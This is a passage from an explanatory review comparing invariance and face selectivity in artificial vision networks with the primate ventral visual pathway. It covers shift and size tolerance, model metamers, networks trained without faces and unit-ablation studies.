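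HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, has the same alternation. Its S units have the AND-like tuning described earlier, and each C unit outputs the largest of its inputs, which come from neighbouring positions and similar sizes. Taking the maximum keeps several weak matches from outweighing one strong match, as they can in a sum. Suppose four S units measure how well four places in an image match a nose. A nose in one place gives 9, 0, 0 and 0, and a patterned wallpaper gives 3, 3, 3 and 3. The sum is larger for the wallpaper (12 against 9), but the maximum is larger for the nose (9 against 3).

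Modern convolutional networks keep the Neocognitron's shared weights and its stages that combine neighbouring positions, but training adjusts the weights of all the layers together to reduce errors in the final output.

### Convolution and pooling in numbers

A convolution applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. This produces a response map, which shows how strongly the feature detected by those weights is present at each position. Pooling combines neighbouring values in the map. The table shows one row of a response map as the feature moves across the image.

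| | Original position | Shifted by one place | Shifted by two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response map | 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Maximum of the whole row | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum of each successive pair | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 0 |
| Every second value, starting with the first | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) defines an operation f as equivariant to a shift τ of an image x when f(τx) = τf(x), and invariant when f(τx) = f(x). The response map is equivariant because shifting the image only shifts the map, apart from features that leave the edge. The maximum of the whole row is invariant, but it contains no information about where the feature is.

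Taking the maximum of each pair gives neither property exactly. When the feature moves by two places, the pooled row moves by one. But when the feature moves by one place, the pooled row changes from 1, 3, 0, 0 to 0, 3, 1, 0, which is not a shifted copy. In general, a network that halves its maps five times is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

Many networks shrink their maps by skipping values, as in the last row of the table. This can change the result much more. The peak of 3 survives in the original position but disappears after a shift of one place, so a later unit that took the maximum would respond with 3 in one case and 1 in the other. Engineers call this error aliasing, and it occurs whenever samples are too far apart to capture the detail between them.

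Blurring the map before skipping values reduces the error. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the values that remain are 0.25, 2, 0.25, 0 for the original position and 0, 1.25, 1.25, 0 after the shift. Both rows add up to 2.5, whereas without blurring they add up to 3 and 2. The peaks still differ, so blurring helps a later stage more if that stage averages the values than if it takes their maximum.

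Convolution helps much less with changes of size, lighting or viewpoint than with changes of position. A face at twice the size is not a shifted copy of the original, so sharing weights across positions does not make the network respond to both in the same way. A network has to get that tolerance from additional pooling, as in HMAX, or from training.

### Tolerance from varied images

The simplest way to train a network to be tolerant is to vary the training images and keep their labels the same. Programs routinely crop each photograph at random, enlarge the crop and flip it from left to right. The network reduces its errors only if it gives all these versions the same label.

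This kind of tolerance may not extend to unfamiliar images. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) distinguishes full from partial invariance to shifts. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant system does so only for patterns that resemble something in its training set. A unit that takes the maximum of an exactly equivariant map is fully invariant, but a network that depends on varied training images for its tolerance may be only partially invariant.

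Self-supervised training produces tolerance without labeled images. In a common version, a program takes two crops of one photograph and adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs for the two become more alike. Several methods also push apart the outputs for different photographs, to stop the network from giving the same output for every image. The designer's choice of alterations, such as cropping, determines which changes the network learns to tolerate. Two crops of a portrait show the face at different positions and sizes, but not from different viewpoints.

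### Tolerance from successive views

The network VisNet learns from the order in which images appear. Activity left over from one image affects how its weights change in response to the next, a mechanism that Li and DiCarlo's swap experiments tested in monkeys. Edmund Rolls, one of the neuroscientists who measured the size tolerance of face cells, proposed the idea behind VisNet. The network's four layers correspond roughly to V2, V4, posterior IT and anterior IT, and they receive input from filters that imitate V1 cells.

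Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, describe the latest version, VisNet3. Each neuron has a trace, ȳ, which is a fading record of its recent activity:

ȳ(t) = (1 − η)y(t) + ηȳ(t − 1)

Here y(t) is the neuron's response to the current image, and η, typically 0.8, determines how slowly the trace fades. Suppose a neuron with no previous activity responds to a left profile with 1. Its trace rises to 0.2. If a frontal view of the same face comes next and the neuron does not respond to it, the trace is still available when the new inputs arrive. The weights then change according to this rule:

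Δwⱼ = αȳ(t − 1)(xⱼ − wⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the strength of input j, wⱼ is its weight and α sets the speed of learning. If xⱼ is greater than wⱼ during the frontal view, the weight grows, even though the neuron did not fire to that view. The weights of inactive inputs shrink, which makes the neuron less likely to respond to other objects.

The first layer's learning rule does not include a trace, because this layer has to detect combinations of features, such as a vertical bar joined to a horizontal one to make an L, before later layers learn to tolerate changes. If the network first became tolerant to the position of each bar, it could not tell an L from a T.

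Earlier versions of VisNet rescaled all of a neuron's weights after every step to stop them from growing without limit. Zhang and colleagues consider this rescaling biologically implausible. They compared it with the new rule and with Oja's rule, which Leibo and colleagues used to explain mirror-symmetric cells. A network scores 1 if its last layer responds the same way to all views of an object and differently to any other object. With nine objects shown from nine angles each, the average scores were 0.92 for the new rule, 0.77 for Oja's rule and 0.44 for rescaling.

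A version with 65,536 neurons in each layer scored 0.85 after learning 100 objects but 0.50 after learning 800, below the required 0.6. All these tests used the training views, which were 40 degrees apart, so they show that VisNet3 can connect views it has received in sequence, but not that it can recognise an object from a new angle.

Zhang and colleagues argue that VisNet is a more plausible model of the brain than a convolutional network, because VisNet adjusts each connection using only signals available at that connection. A convolutional network needs error signals from its output, and it copies weights from one position to all the others.

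### Failures after small shifts

Azulay and Weiss found in 2018 that shifting an image by one pixel could drastically change a convolutional network's output. One fixed change, too small for people to notice, altered the networks' answers about 30% of the time. Many researchers had assumed that small shifts would hardly affect these networks, because they combine equivariant maps with pooling.

Larger networks and much larger training sets did not solve the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested networks including OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained without labels. A shift of one pixel significantly changed the network's representation of about 40% of the test images. If an image 224 pixels wide covered 10 degrees of a monkey's visual field, one pixel would cover less than a twentieth of a degree. The shift that silenced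 many IT cells in DiCarlo and Maunsell's experiment was more than 30 times as large.

Transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks in many applications, and their basic design has less built-in tolerance to shifts. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patch's location to that list. Later layers use an operation called attention to update each list with information from all the other patches. Shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Shifting it by a whole patch moves the contents intact to a new position, where they are combined with a different location code.

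Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a transformer called XCiT to remove these problems. XCiT already used several convolutions instead of a single abrupt division into patches, and its attention was equivariant. Michaeli and Soudry took out the location codes and filtered out fine detail before each reduction in size. They also tested adaptive sampling, which chooses which values to keep by their strength instead of their place in the row. In the table above, it would keep 0, 3, 0, 0 both before and after the one-place shift.

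| Version of XCiT-Small | Correct answers | Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a half-pixel shift | Correct at every whole-pixel shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| Redesigned | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

An image counts in the last column only if the network classified it correctly at every shift of up to six pixels in each direction. The standard network fails this test on about one in seven of the images it otherwise gets right. The redesigned network fails on fewer than one in a hundred, but it took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard network.

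All the shifts in the table were cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite one. When a camera moves, new content comes into view instead. Shifman and Weiss found that, on 11% of images, realistic one-pixel shifts could still fool networks designed to withstand cyclic ones. Michaeli and Soudry's network did better than other transformers after more realistic shifts, although it lost its near-perfect consistency. An ordinary vision transformer did worst when the shift moved part of the image out of view, but did surprisingly well with shifts of less than a pixel.

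These results show that training alone can produce high accuracy and some tolerance to shifts, but that near-complete tolerance requires a design that preserves equivariance at every step.

### Failures after changes of size

To find out what determines tolerance to smaller images, Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, tested 20 image classifiers, including two transformers. For each network, Kirupakaran found the smallest image scale at which it kept a set fraction of its full-size accuracy. More accurate networks tolerated smaller images (r = −0.89). The relationship was approximately:

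smallest scale = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy

By this formula, a network with 70% accuracy needs images at 74% of full size to keep the required fraction of its performance, while one with 80% accuracy needs only 61%. Once accuracy was taken into account, the number of weights explained almost nothing more. The type of network made no significant difference either, but with only 20 networks in seven families, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

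Shrinking an image also removes fine detail, so the test measures more than tolerance to size. A network might fail because it relies on fur texture rather than because the animal is too small. Rolls and Baylis reported the 12-fold range of sizes for the responses of single face cells, so it cannot be compared directly with the accuracy of a whole network.

### Images that match only for the network

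Failures after small shifts show that networks respond to changes that people barely notice. Networks can also give the same response to images that look completely different to people. Pooling can cause both useful and unwanted invariance. For example, a unit that takes the maximum of a whole feature map gives the same response to a single eye anywhere in the image, but also to eight eyes in a row.

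Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such images without deciding in advance which changes to test. They put a photograph into a network and recorded the activity, a, of all the units in one layer. Then they started with an image of random noise, which produced different activity, a′, in the same layer. A program repeatedly adjusted the pixels of the noise image to reduce the relative difference between the two:

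‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a photograph does. The network's weights stay fixed while the image is made. Signals in these networks travel in only one direction, so all later layers also respond almost identically to the two images, and the network gives both the same name. Earlier layers may respond quite differently.

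If the network is invariant only to changes that do not affect human recognition, people should be able to recognise its metamers, even when they can see that the metamers differ from the photograph. Passing this test is weak evidence that a network resembles human vision. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be copies of the photograph.

Feather and colleagues tested ten networks trained to name objects, five of them on especially large image sets. In each experiment, about 20 people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. People could recognise metamers from the early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (about 6%) for the last layers. Many of the last layers' metamers looked like noise, yet the networks still classified them as they did the photographs.

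Training with category labels was not the cause, because four self-supervised networks gave similar results even though their training explicitly rewarded invariance to natural-looking changes such as cropping. Training networks to rely less on texture and more on shape did not help. The researchers report analogous results for HMAX, so the problem is not limited to networks trained on millions of photographs. The 16 categories included dogs, clocks and keyboards but no human faces, so the experiment does not show how far face-selective units share these invariances.

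### What makes metamers easier to recognise

People recognised metamers from every adversarially trained network better than those from standard networks. In adversarial training, a program makes tiny changes to the training images that are designed to make the network give the wrong answer. The changes are usually invisible to people, and the network learns to give the original answer despite them. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers easier to recognise. People still did not fully recognise metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks.

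Adversarial training did not guarantee this improvement, because it makes a network more tolerant to changes that people do not notice, but not necessarily more sensitive to those they do. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted adversarial changes did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099).

Reducing aliasing also made metamers easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues compared a version of AlexNet that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its maps with a version whose first stage imitated V1. The two resisted adversarial changes equally well, but people recognised metamers from the version with less aliasing much more often. Most of the improvement was in the intermediate layers, with little in the last layers.

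Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of standard networks were generally as unrecognisable to other networks as to people. Each network therefore seems to have individual invariances that the task does not require. People might have them too, but testing for them this way would require access to all the responses in a person's visual system. However, changes in training and design reduced the networks' individual invariances, so a system can recognise objects with fewer of them.

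### Metamers for several networks at once

If each network's individual invariances make its metamers unrecognisable, an image that has to match in several networks should be easier to recognise, because each added network leaves fewer ways for the image to change. For example, suppose an image has three pixels with the values 1, 2 and 3, and one network responds only to the sum of the first two. Its metamers include (0, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 90). If a second network responds only to the sum of the last two, (0, 3, 2) still matches in both networks, but (1, 2, 90) does not.

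Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, adjusted each image for several networks in turn. Metamers made with four convolutional networks remained recognisable even when they matched layers 80% of the way through each network. On average, other networks correctly classified 42% of the images matched to late layers, whereas most earlier experiments had reached less than 20%.

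The same method did not work for four transformers. After adversarial training, their metamers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them. This may be because attention combines information from the whole image and preserves its general texture better than the details that other networks use. A natural-looking metamer may therefore lack the information needed for recognition.

These results qualify the pessimistic reading of the 2023 experiment, because they suggest that the invariances shared by different convolutional networks preserve much of what makes an object recognisable. Metamers from single networks still became unrecognisable in late layers, so the results give no reason to think that any single network is more like a person. Lukas and colleagues scored recognition with other networks rather than in a controlled experiment with people. Recognition by networks closely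 followed recognition by people in the 2023 study, but nobody has confirmed that this also holds for metamers made from several networks.

Different types of network tolerate different image changes, even when researchers fit them to the same brain responses. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used 80 networks from 15 families to predict fMRI responses in human V1 and V4. They then made images that left one family's predictions almost unchanged and tested those images on the other families. The average error was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs.

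### Starting from human perception

Model metamers show which changes a network tolerates, and people's responses then show whether they tolerate them too. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) started with people instead. They changed a photograph step by step and used people's answers to find the smallest change they could notice. They used an adversarially trained network only to define the kinds of change, which affected statistics of its early, middle or late features. On each trial, a person saw two images and decided which one a third image matched.

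People were less sensitive to changes in the early features than in the late ones, and Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network resembles human vision less closely in its early stages. Feather and colleagues found the largest discrepancies in late layers. The two findings are compatible because Kamao and colleagues measured whether people notice changes in features, while Feather and colleagues measured whether people recognise metamers. Someone can miss a change in fine texture that a network registers and still recognise every metamer from an early layer. Kamao and colleagues' comparison between layers also depends on their choice to scale each change by how much that feature varied across 1,000 photographs.

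### Searching for the limits of invariance

Metamers match the activity of a whole layer, which is a stricter requirement than physiologists usually set when they test which changes a single cell tolerates. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, developed a search called Stretch-and-Squeeze that finds the changes a single unit tolerates. It starts with an image that strongly activates the unit, then looks for images that differ from the first as much as possible, either in their pixels or in an earlier layer of the network, but change the unit's response as little as possible.

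In this search, a generative network produces a batch of images, and the program keeps those that best meet the two aims and varies them to produce the next batch. Unlike programs that make metamers, the search doesn't need to calculate how each pixel affects the unit.

The images found for 77 output units of an adversarially trained network differed from the originals more than two ordinary photographs typically differ. The units' responses fell by an average of 34%, so "very tolerant" describes them better than the researchers' term, "invariant". Shifting, rotating or resizing the original image changed its pixels less, but in the most extreme cases reduced the response much more. The standard tests of tolerance can therefore miss the changes that a unit tolerates best.

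When the search maximised the difference in pixels, it mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising the difference in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a late layer more often changed the object's pose or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then sorted images of this kind into 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard network, which agrees with the results for metamers. But this advantage shrank when the search changed deeper layers. Recognition of the adversarially trained network's images was best when the search had changed the pixels and worst when it had changed a late layer, and the order was reversed for the standard network.

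The standard network's result is compatible with the finding that people recognise metamers from late layers least. For metamers, depth refers to the layer where activity must stay the same, while in this experiment it refers to the layer where activity must change. A large change in a late layer reflects a difference that the network represents, such as a new pose, and people can often still recognise the object. The standard network may discard a large change in the pixels that makes the object unrecognisable to people.

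The experiment shows a limit of adversarial training, which makes networks more like people in their tolerance to changes in brightness and contrast than in their tolerance to more abstract changes. This may depend on the type of adversarial training, because a version that limited the largest change to any one pixel gave images that stayed recognisable at every depth, at least to other networks trained in the same way. The generative network also tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so the search could have missed the noise-like images that Feather and colleagues found.

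Since the search needs only a unit's responses, experimenters could in principle use it on a face cell. It found similar images when Tausani and colleagues limited it to a small fraction of the units in the earlier layer, as electrodes would. They have not yet tried it in an animal. A recording session is short and a cell's response to the same picture varies, so the search would have to work with far fewer and noisier measurements. If it succeeded, researchers could compare the changes that face cells and face-selective units tolerate, without first choosing whether to test size, position or viewpoint.

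## How face-selective units arise in artificial networks

Researchers must find a network's face-selective units before comparing them with face cells. Most use a functional localizer, the procedure that locates the FFA in a person. The person looks at pictures of faces, objects and scenes in a scanner, and the experimenter selects the parts of the cortex that respond more to faces than to each of the other categories. In a network, a program records every unit's output for similar pictures and makes the same comparisons for each unit.

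Unlike a brain, a network usually responds to a picture in the same way every time, so each picture has to be shown only once. The usual test statistic, t, compares the difference between a unit's average responses to two categories with the variation from picture to picture. With n pictures in each category, it is related to the d′ described earlier:

t = d′ × √(n/2)

The same statistical threshold can therefore be lenient or strict, depending on the number of pictures. At p < 0.001, a unit passes with a d′ of about 0.38 if there are 150 pictures per category, but needs about 1.3 if there are 15.

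The score used to select units may matter less than the pictures used. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) selected units in a self-supervised network with a t-test and then with a rule that required twice the response. The two methods selected somewhat different numbers of units, but both sets had very similar average responses to new pictures. As with single cells, the result also depends on which categories the test includes. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) finds this limitation throughout research on category-selective regions.

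### Units in networks with random weights

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reported face-selective units in a network with random weights, which suggests that such units can arise without training. They gave AlexNet's convolutional layers random weights and showed the network 200 greyscale pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other categories at p < 0.001. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (about 0.6%) met this criterion.

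There were more face-selective units than chance would produce. If no unit had a real preference, about 22 would pass a comparison between faces and one other category, and fewer would pass all five comparisons. The units' average selectivity was similar to that of 158 face cells recorded in monkeys. They responded less to scrambled and upside-down faces than to normal ones, and also responded to faces from other collections.

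Baek and colleagues explain this by the fact that faces look alike. A random combination of features gives similar values for pictures that look alike, and among thousands of random combinations, some will give high values for faces. The same should happen with other categories whose members look alike. The researchers found selective units for 39 of 1,000 object categories, and categories whose pictures evoked more similar responses tended to have more of these units (r = 0.59).

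Three later studies of untrained networks found that such preferences do not reliably carry over to new pictures. Prince and colleagues tested AlexNet. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested 20 networks, including transformers.

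| Study | Rule for selecting units | Result with a second set of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | p < 0.001 against each of five categories | New faces evoked larger responses than non-face pictures |
| Prince and colleagues | t-test, corrected for the number of tests | The units' preferences did not carry over |
| Janini and Cichy | p < 0.001 against objects and against scenes | Faces did not evoke larger responses than all other categories |
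| Dipani and Ratan Murty | t > 7 against each of five categories, then t > 3 | No network met the stricter rule for faces, bodies and scenes; preferences found with the looser rule did not consistently carry over |

Janini and Cichy used the same selection threshold as Baek and colleagues, so the threshold does not explain the conflict, but their second step was different. Baek and colleagues' new collections contained only faces, which they compared with non-face pictures as a group. Janini and Cichy replaced both the faces and the other pictures, and required faces to evoke a larger response than every other category. A unit that responds to any pale oval with dark spots could pass Baek and colleagues' test with many collections of faces, but would fail Janini and Cichy's if the new objects included such ovals.

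The 2021 measurements do not show that random weights produce a preference for faces that persists when new objects are tested, though the measurements themselves may well be correct. Baek and colleagues' evidence for tolerance to viewpoint is also weak. They called a unit viewpoint-invariant if its responses did not differ significantly across five views, with ten faces per view. A unit whose responses vary greatly from face to face can easily pass this test, because that variation makes an effect of viewpoint hard to detect.

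Baek and colleagues also trained a decoder to detect faces from the units' responses. It did nearly as well with only the face-selective units as with the whole layer. But it did about as well with units selective for other categories, so detecting faces in this test did not require face-selective units.

### Training without faces

Training a network on objects other than faces might produce face-selective units, because many objects share features with faces, such as curves, symmetry and dark spots. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed pictures with faces from AlexNet's training set, using a face-detection program and two human raters. That left about 663,000 pictures in 736 categories. The raters looked for the faces of humans, other primates and cartoon characters, so the faces of dogs and other animals could remain.

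Xu and colleagues looked for face-selective channels, each the full set of units that share the same weights. They found two in the last convolutional layer of the face-deprived network and four in an ordinary AlexNet. Faces evoked on average 3.63 times the response to the next most effective category in the ordinary network, but only 1.29 times in the deprived network, whose channels would therefore fail the twofold rule often used for face cells. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two such channels. The deprived network's channels responded about equally to upright and inverted faces, whereas the ordinary network's responded more to upright ones.

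Despite this weak selectivity, a decoder using the deprived network's last convolutional layer told 133 people apart with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the ordinary network and less than 1% by chance. The researchers had trained the decoder on 250 photographs of each person, so the result does not show that a network can recognise people without any experience of faces. The decoder also had an intermediate layer of 4,096 units, so it could compute much more than a weighted sum and may have done much of the separation itself.

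Baek and colleagues also tested how training affects face selectivity. Training on 500 categories without recognisable faces reduced it below the level in untrained networks, and adding a labelled category of faces raised it above that level. But even the networks trained with the face category had fewer face-selective units than untrained ones.

### Monkeys raised without faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, similarly kept three macaques from seeing faces. Staff wearing welders' masks raised them by hand, behind a curtain that hid other monkeys. The macaques had toys, furry surrogate mothers and daily play, and could see people's bodies and gloved hands. Four other monkeys grew up normally.

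By about 200 days of age, the normally raised monkeys had stable face patches. In the deprived monkeys, scans showed only weak and inconsistent selectivity for faces, or none. But these monkeys had a normal map of the visual field across their visual cortex, and regions selective for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, so the deprivation specifically affected selectivity for faces.

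When the monkeys looked freely at pictures containing both faces and hands, the normally raised ones looked more at the faces and the deprived ones more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that young monkeys learn to look at whatever matters in their surroundings, and that where they look determines which categories each part of IT comes to represent. Monkeys tend to look straight at faces, which would explain why face patches form in parts of IT that mainly represent the centre of gaze.

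Another possibility is that monkeys are born with a face region but lose it if they don't use it. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that face selectivity emerged only gradually in four normally raised infants scanned repeatedly. At one month, the regions that would become face patches responded more to faces than to scenes, but not more to faces than to objects. Arcaro and colleagues take this as evidence against an inborn face region. An inborn region that could be detected only after use would be very hard to distinguish from a learned one.

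*Face processing in animal models* cites experiments in which Japanese macaques raised without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, and infers that monkeys have an inborn, coarse representation of faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that in one of these experiments, the deprived animals' preference was not statistically significant. Even a significant preference would not show that the animals already had face patches.

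The deprived monkeys had plenty of visual experience without faces, so they resemble the network of Xu and colleagues more than an untrained network. That network still had a few weakly face-selective channels, whereas the monkeys had no normal face patches. These results are compatible, because fMRI could miss a few weakly face-selective cells among many others. Nobody recorded from single cells in the monkeys, so the experiment shows that face patches need experience of faces, but not that every face cell does.

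The monkeys' loss also seems to be lasting. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that even after the deprived monkeys saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

### Eight self-supervised networks and the FFA

Janini and Cichy made the most detailed comparison with the human brain, using eight self-supervised ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some of the photographs include people's faces, but training never required the networks to recognise them.

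Janini and Cichy selected candidate face-selective units with 150 pictures each of faces, objects and scenes. They then tested the candidates with two other sets of pictures, one in colour on white backgrounds and the other in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. In the final stage of every network, the candidates made up about 3.6% of the units and, as a group, preferred faces to every other category in both sets. Candidates from earlier stages did not keep their preference.

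The researchers then assembled 5,152 pictures in 40 groups, based on earlier studies of the FFA and the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes. They scanned 32 people and located each person's FFA with the same pictures and comparisons they had used for the networks. They compared the FFA's response profile, meaning its average response to each group, with the average responses of the face-selective units.

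The profiles of the face-selective units and the FFA had an average correlation of 0.73. Without pictures of faces it was 0.59, so their responses to the other pictures were also similar. For the scene-selective units and the place area, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.83. Noise in the scans cannot explain why the correlations were lower for faces, because the FFA profile was almost perfectly reliable (0.985).

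The FFA and the units both responded more to round objects than to angular ones, and more to animals than to other objects. They still responded more to animals after the researchers distorted the pictures until people could not recognise what they showed, so part of this preference must come from fairly simple visual features.

The networks matched the FFA less well for pictures that only partly resemble a real face. The FFA responded more to animal faces, illusory faces in objects, cartoon faces and isolated eyes than to ordinary objects. The networks' units consistently did so only for animal faces and illusory faces. Only one network responded significantly more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four did the opposite. Four networks responded more to isolated eyes than to objects, and three responded more to objects. The cartoons were black line drawings without the shading and texture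 of real faces, so the units may depend more on those cues than the FFA does.

Dipani and Ratan Murty reached a more negative conclusion about trained networks. They compared 35 of them with the brains of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. After correction for noise, the FFA's responses in different people had a median correlation of 0.98. The face-selective units of the best network fell 0.32 short of this. Different localizers also picked out very different units in the same network.

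The two studies disagree partly because they measured similarity at different scales. Janini and Cichy compared responses averaged over groups of pictures, most containing 100 or more, and this averaging cancels out many differences between individual pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to single photographs. A network's units can therefore share the FFA's broad preferences but respond quite differently from it to particular pictures. For example, Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the units' responses to human and animal faces differed more than the FFA's did.

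### Selectivity when the size changes

Janini and Cichy also tested selectivity and tolerance together, in both the brain and networks, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of the two properties so far. They showed faces, scenes and objects at full size and at a third of the width and height, surrounded by grey. For people in the scanner, the pictures were 6.75 or 2.25 degrees across.

They tested relative tolerance by checking whether the preference for faces survived the change of size. They also used a linear model to estimate how much category and size each affected the response. If size has a large effect, absolute tolerance is poor. These invented responses show how a system can pass the first test but fail the second.

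| | Large face | Large object | Small face | Small object | Effect of category | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| System 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The effect of category is the average difference in response between faces and objects, and the effect of size is the average difference in response between large and small pictures. Both systems respond more to a face than to an object of the same size. But system 2 responds more to a large object than to a small face, so its response alone is not enough to tell whether a face is present.

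In the FFA, as in system 1, category had a larger effect than size. The networks' face-selective units also preferred faces at both sizes, but category had the larger effect in only four of the eight networks. Size had the larger effect in one, and the two effects did not differ significantly in the other three.

A lack of varied training probably wasn't the cause, since training included crops covering as little as 8% of a photograph. Janini and Cichy suggest that the networks may separate objects from their backgrounds less well than people do, so the grey surround may have affected the units more. Another possibility is that training left many units responding mainly to a small part of the image.

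A threefold change in width is small compared with the median 12-fold range over which Rolls and Baylis's face cells kept at least half their maximum response. Rolls and Baylis measured single cells, whereas Janini and Cichy averaged over many units or over the whole FFA, so the same test on single face cells and single units could give a different result.

### Learning a feature and using it

Janini and Cichy conclude that general visual learning is enough to produce many of the FFA's preferences. They distinguish how a feature arises from what it is used for, and do not claim that the FFA lacks a specialised role in recognising faces. Learning without labels could produce varied features, some of which later stages use mainly for faces. The experiment does not show that the brain learns this way, because they did not compare these networks with any trained specifically on faces.

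That comparison matters most for telling people apart across views. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham and Yovel (2020) trained two networks of the same design, one to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and the other to recognise 1,000 people. They then gave both networks photographs of 15 new people, facing forward and turned to the left at two angles.

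Researchers compared a face-trained network with an object-trained one by measuring the distance between the activity patterns that each pair of photographs produced in a layer. In the last layer of the face-trained network, two different people seen from the front were farther apart than two views of the same person. The last layer of the object-trained network showed the opposite pattern, with view affecting the distance more than identity. The early layers of both networks also grouped faces by view. The face-trained network therefore shifted from grouping faces by view to grouping them by person, much as the monkey face patches do from ML to AM.

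Abudarham and Yovel conclude that a general object system cannot recognise faces regardless of viewpoint. Distances between responses are not enough to establish this, because they weight every unit equally. Suppose two units respond to person A with (0, 0) from the front and (10, 0) from the side, and to person B with (0, 1) and (10, 1). The two views of A are ten times as far apart as the front views of A and B, yet the second unit alone identifies the person in both views. A decoder trained on one view and tested on another could show whether the object-trained network contains such information.

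In a further experiment, Abudarham and Yovel kept most of the object-trained network's layers fixed and retrained only the last ones on faces. Retraining one layer was not enough, but with two retrained, the network responded to changes in facial features almost exactly as the fully face-trained network did. It had become sensitive to features that people use to recognise someone from different angles, such as eye shape and lip thickness. Most of the processing can therefore be shared with object recognition, and only the final stages need training on faces.

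It is still unclear whether those stages need faces in particular. The object-trained network had to learn that different cars belong together, whereas the face-trained network had to tell individuals apart, so either the faces or the task could explain the difference between the networks. Training a network to recognise individual cars or birds would distinguish these explanations. If its last layers grouped new faces by person across views, practice in telling individuals apart would be enough, even without faces.

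## What happens when selective units are removed from networks

Researchers can test whether selective units contribute to a network's performance by ablating them, usually by setting a unit's output to zero for every image. Most of this work concerns ordinary object categories, and it began with the finding that a unit's selectivity hardly predicts how much removing it harms performance.

### The class selectivity index

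Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored each unit with a class selectivity index, where a class is a category the network has to name:

index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to the class that drives it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. Suppose a unit's average response is 12 to dogs, 6 to cats, 4 to boats and 2 to cars. The average for the other three classes is 4, so the index is (12 − 4) / (12 + 4) = 0.5. The formula is the same as for the face selectivity index, with the unit's best class in place of faces.

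When there are many classes, a unit can have a high index without singling out one of them. A unit whose activation is 10 for ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0 for the rest has an index of 0.98, but it cannot tell those ten classes apart. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class has a low index. They therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which counts information about several classes, and got similar results.

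### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested three image-classification networks: a small one without convolutions for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for tiny photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs. In the two convolutional networks, they removed a whole channel at a time. Most later studies do the same and call each channel a unit.

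In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Removing highly selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

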